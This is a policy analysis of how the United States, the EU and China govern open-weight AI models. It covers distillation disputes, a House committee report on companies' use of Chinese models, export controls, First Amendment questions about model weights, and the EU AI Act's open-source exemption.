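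Bessent called distillation theft. In a passage quoted by Willison, the July letter's signatories instead describe it as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and ask policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques with misappropriation. Masnick compares distillation to learning from someone else's work. He also considers the complaint hypocritical coming from companies that trained their models on other people's writing, and notes that Anthropic paid authors a large settlement over pirated books.

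The two sides are partly talking about different conduct. A company that distils its own large model into a smaller one harms nobody, but one that opens thousands of accounts under false names to get round a ban is breaking its contract and possibly the law, even if training on the model's answers is legal. Copyright is unlikely to settle the matter, because American law doesn't protect text written entirely by a machine. A rule against fraudulent access seems easier to justify than a rule against distillation in general.

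It is harder to establish how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models, because most of the evidence is in American companies' logs and in classified material. Masnick doubts the claim that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been out only briefly and was unavailable for part of that time. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

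Proof of distillation would be little evidence about whether to restrict open models, because a Chinese company could distil an American model and keep the result closed. Amodei accepts that the open weights matter far less than the operation behind them. Punishing the company also wouldn't remove existing copies of its model. Z.AI has continued to publish models despite being on the Entity List, which requires American companies to get a licence to supply it.

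*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, no Chinese developer had been put on that list for distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made distillation harder by technical means, such as stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

### The House report

Distillation was also one of the reasons two House committees opened an inquiry in April 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The committees asked how American companies had come to use Chinese models and whether the United States offered a good enough alternative (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Their two Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November.

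They reached five main findings:

- **Use:** American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this is hard to track because nobody needs a contract to download one.
- **Reasons:** Companies choose these models for their price, adaptability and performance, and American developers offer no competitive open alternative.
- **Distillation:** Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese developers.
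- **Strategy:** The Chinese government uses open models to make other countries dependent, and developers have begun to charge for them.
- **Risk:** The dangers are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss some of their flaws.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the three companies the committees studied. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, including one in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, and it defined significant use as spending at least $5,000 on running them.

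The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone equipment. Congress heard a warning about them in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models are harder to trace than radios because people can adapt and rename them.

Their own evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash said that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The comparison is stronger on habit, since a company that has built many products on cheap models may find it expensive to change if later versions come with worse terms.

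The finding on distillation goes further than the public evidence. The September advisory supports the claim that the campaigns took place. The claim that much of China's progress depends on them is harder to support, because Chinese developers have also published their own methods, which others have used.

The chairmen make 12 recommendations, including an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Neither Bot Mutiny's account nor Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, mentions a proposal for a general ban on private use.

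Smalley quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, warnings alone won't change much, but a cheap American alternative might.

### Disclosure and procurement

The Trump administration has considered a milder measure than the chairmen's. In November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger business or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

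Airbnb's guests would learn from such a notice that a Chinese model answers their questions, but not whether this puts them at risk. They might assume that their data goes to China, although the model runs on American servers. A more useful notice would state who runs the model, where the data goes and whether anyone has tested the model. Companies also need to know which models they use before they can disclose them. A business that buys a tool like Cursor might not know which model is inside it, and a bill of materials would help.

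Procurement limits are already in force. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek, and that agencies can ask for exceptions. The order doesn't apply to national security systems. It is dated 24 July, but the government didn't announce it until October.

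The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. The order's narrow scope is an advantage because a government can enforce a rule on its own computers and can justify more caution with tax records than with restaurant reviews. The hardest part will be identifying suppliers' products that contain DeepSeek's weights under another name.

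### What export controls can't reach

Export controls normally stop a company from sending something abroad without a licence. They suit chips, which are physical objects that few companies make, and they suit closed weights reasonably well as long as the owner keeps them secure. Once a developer has put weights on a public website, export controls can no longer keep them from going abroad.

American policy has mostly reflected this. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models, but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. This had the odd result that a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

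Controls on access can also do more damage than intended. A Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 led to a three-week shutdown of Claude Fable 5. It required a licence for Anthropic to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

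Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. Chips are the most obvious point, because a developer needs thousands of them to train its next model. Amodei considers chip controls the most effective measure. However, they work slowly, and Chinese developers have produced strong models despite them.

A control on publishing American model weights would have to ban publication altogether, because a developer can't release a model to all Americans without also releasing it to everyone else. An essay in Just Security argues that checking each user's identity would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse. Another essay in Just Security warns that shutting down American open models would steer universities, start-ups and other governments towards Chinese ones.

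To keep Chinese models out of the United States, the government would need an import restriction. The Commerce Department has the power to prohibit foreign technology that threatens national security, and used it in 2024 to ban sales of software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The department could act against websites and cloud companies that offer the models' open weights, but it couldn't easily find a copy on a private server or one that somebody had fine-tuned and renamed.

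### Are model weights speech?

An American rule against publishing model weights would probably be challenged in court under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they speak.

The argument for free-speech protection goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let him publish it. A federal appeals court sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it has no legal force. But other courts have followed its reasoning, including the appeals court that held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that encryption source code was protected.

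Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. People publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works. Almost everything would count as speech if that were enough to make the padlock speech.

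An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a good claim to count as "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression and use them to produce more of it. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that its rule serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights themselves, but he makes an exception for rules that keep people from using a model at all. Such a rule might violate the users' rights, just as a ban on a video game would. In 2024 he could reply that most people didn't need the weights because they used closed models or reached models through the cloud. That reply is weaker now that so many businesses build on downloaded models.

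Even if model weights count as speech, courts might still allow governments to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government could use the same reasoning if it can show a specific danger, such as a model's ability to carry out attacks.

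The form of any restriction therefore matters a great deal. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are protected but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court imposed such protections on film censorship in 1965, requiring quick decisions, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that a refusal was justified.

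Safety duties that don't require developers to get permission are easier to defend. In 2024 critics attacked SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that covered the most expensive models, partly because it might discourage developers from sharing weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls this objection "quite weak", although the legal scholars who wrote it disagreed with each other about the bill's merits.

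### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act requires less paperwork from developers of open models, up to a certain level of risk. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. They must still meet the other two because published weights reveal little about the training data.

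In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines explaining who qualifies. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The developer can't charge for the model, although it can sell optional extras. A licence fails if it allows only research, limits the number of users, or requires some companies to buy a separate commercial licence. The Commission accepts narrow, proportionate terms that forbid dangerous uses.

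These conditions exclude several of the best-known open-weight models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max fail because of their terms for large companies that sell access to the models. The Apertus and Olmo 3 licences meet the conditions. The EU's test doesn't require training code, so it is still easier to pass than the Open Source AI Definition.

The relief ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six:

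| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 0.33 × 10²⁵ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 0.63 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek-V3 was one of the most capable open-weight models of its time, yet its training used about a twelfth as much computing as the Llama model's. The threshold is therefore a rough guide to danger. The Commission can designate a model below it, and a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless.

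Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open models aren't exempt from these duties, because publishing a model's weights doesn't show that the model is safe and makes later corrections harder. The Act doesn't forbid publishing such a model, but a developer may struggle to show that it has reduced the risk enough if other people can remove all of its safeguards. Opponents of mandatory testing describe the same difficulty.

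Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model, but for open weights this could do little more than close the official download page and stop European hosts from offering the model.

### China's two aims

China's government supports open models more explicitly than most. Its cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that users find it hard to leave. The chairmen treat this as evidence of a plan to create dependence. That interpretation fits the government's support for open models, but the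 researchers may not speak for the government, and companies like Moonshot had their own commercial reasons to publish.

Chinese policy has included controls from the start. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on political content, and many must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules apply to public services, so they don't stop a developer from putting weights on a foreign website. A national safety framework from September 2025 addresses open models more directly, warning that flaws in an open model spread to whatever people build on it and that criminals can use it to train harmful models.

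The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would bring its aims of gaining influence abroad and protecting its technology into conflict. Beijing gains influence when foreigners build on Chinese models, but releasing those models also gives its best technology to rivals and leaves it no say over how they use it. The draft seems to favour publishing the weaker models and keeping the strongest at home. Like an American rule, it would affect only future releases.

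### What each case depends on

Those who want restrictions can argue that release is the last point at which anyone can prevent misuse. Testing a model that turns out to be safe delays it by a few weeks, whereas a government that wrongly skips the test can't correct the mistake. This argument depends on tests being able to detect dangerous abilities before release, and on closed models' safeguards being good enough to make closure worthwhile. It also depends on the government having authority over the relevant developers, or an agreement with the governments that do.

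Opponents of restrictions can argue that hospitals, start-ups and researchers would obey them, while criminals would use a copy from elsewhere. Companies that sell closed models would also face less competition, and organisations that defend networks would lose tools they can run themselves. This argument depends on an equally capable model being available elsewhere and on defenders being able to keep up with the misuse.

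Restricting an open model delays access to its capabilities only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Suppose the United States blocks a model for a year, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one after three months. Defenders get three months to prepare, but American users go without the domestic model for twelve. If nobody else publishes an equivalent, defenders get the whole year. It is therefore much easier to justify restricting a model that is well ahead of everything people can download than one that only matches a downloadable model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

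The effects of American restrictions depend partly on what China does next. If Beijing blocks the open release of China's strongest models, American restrictions will delay the spread of dangerous abilities for longer, because fewer substitutes will appear. They will also do more harm, because clinics, universities and governments around the world will have fewer open models to use.
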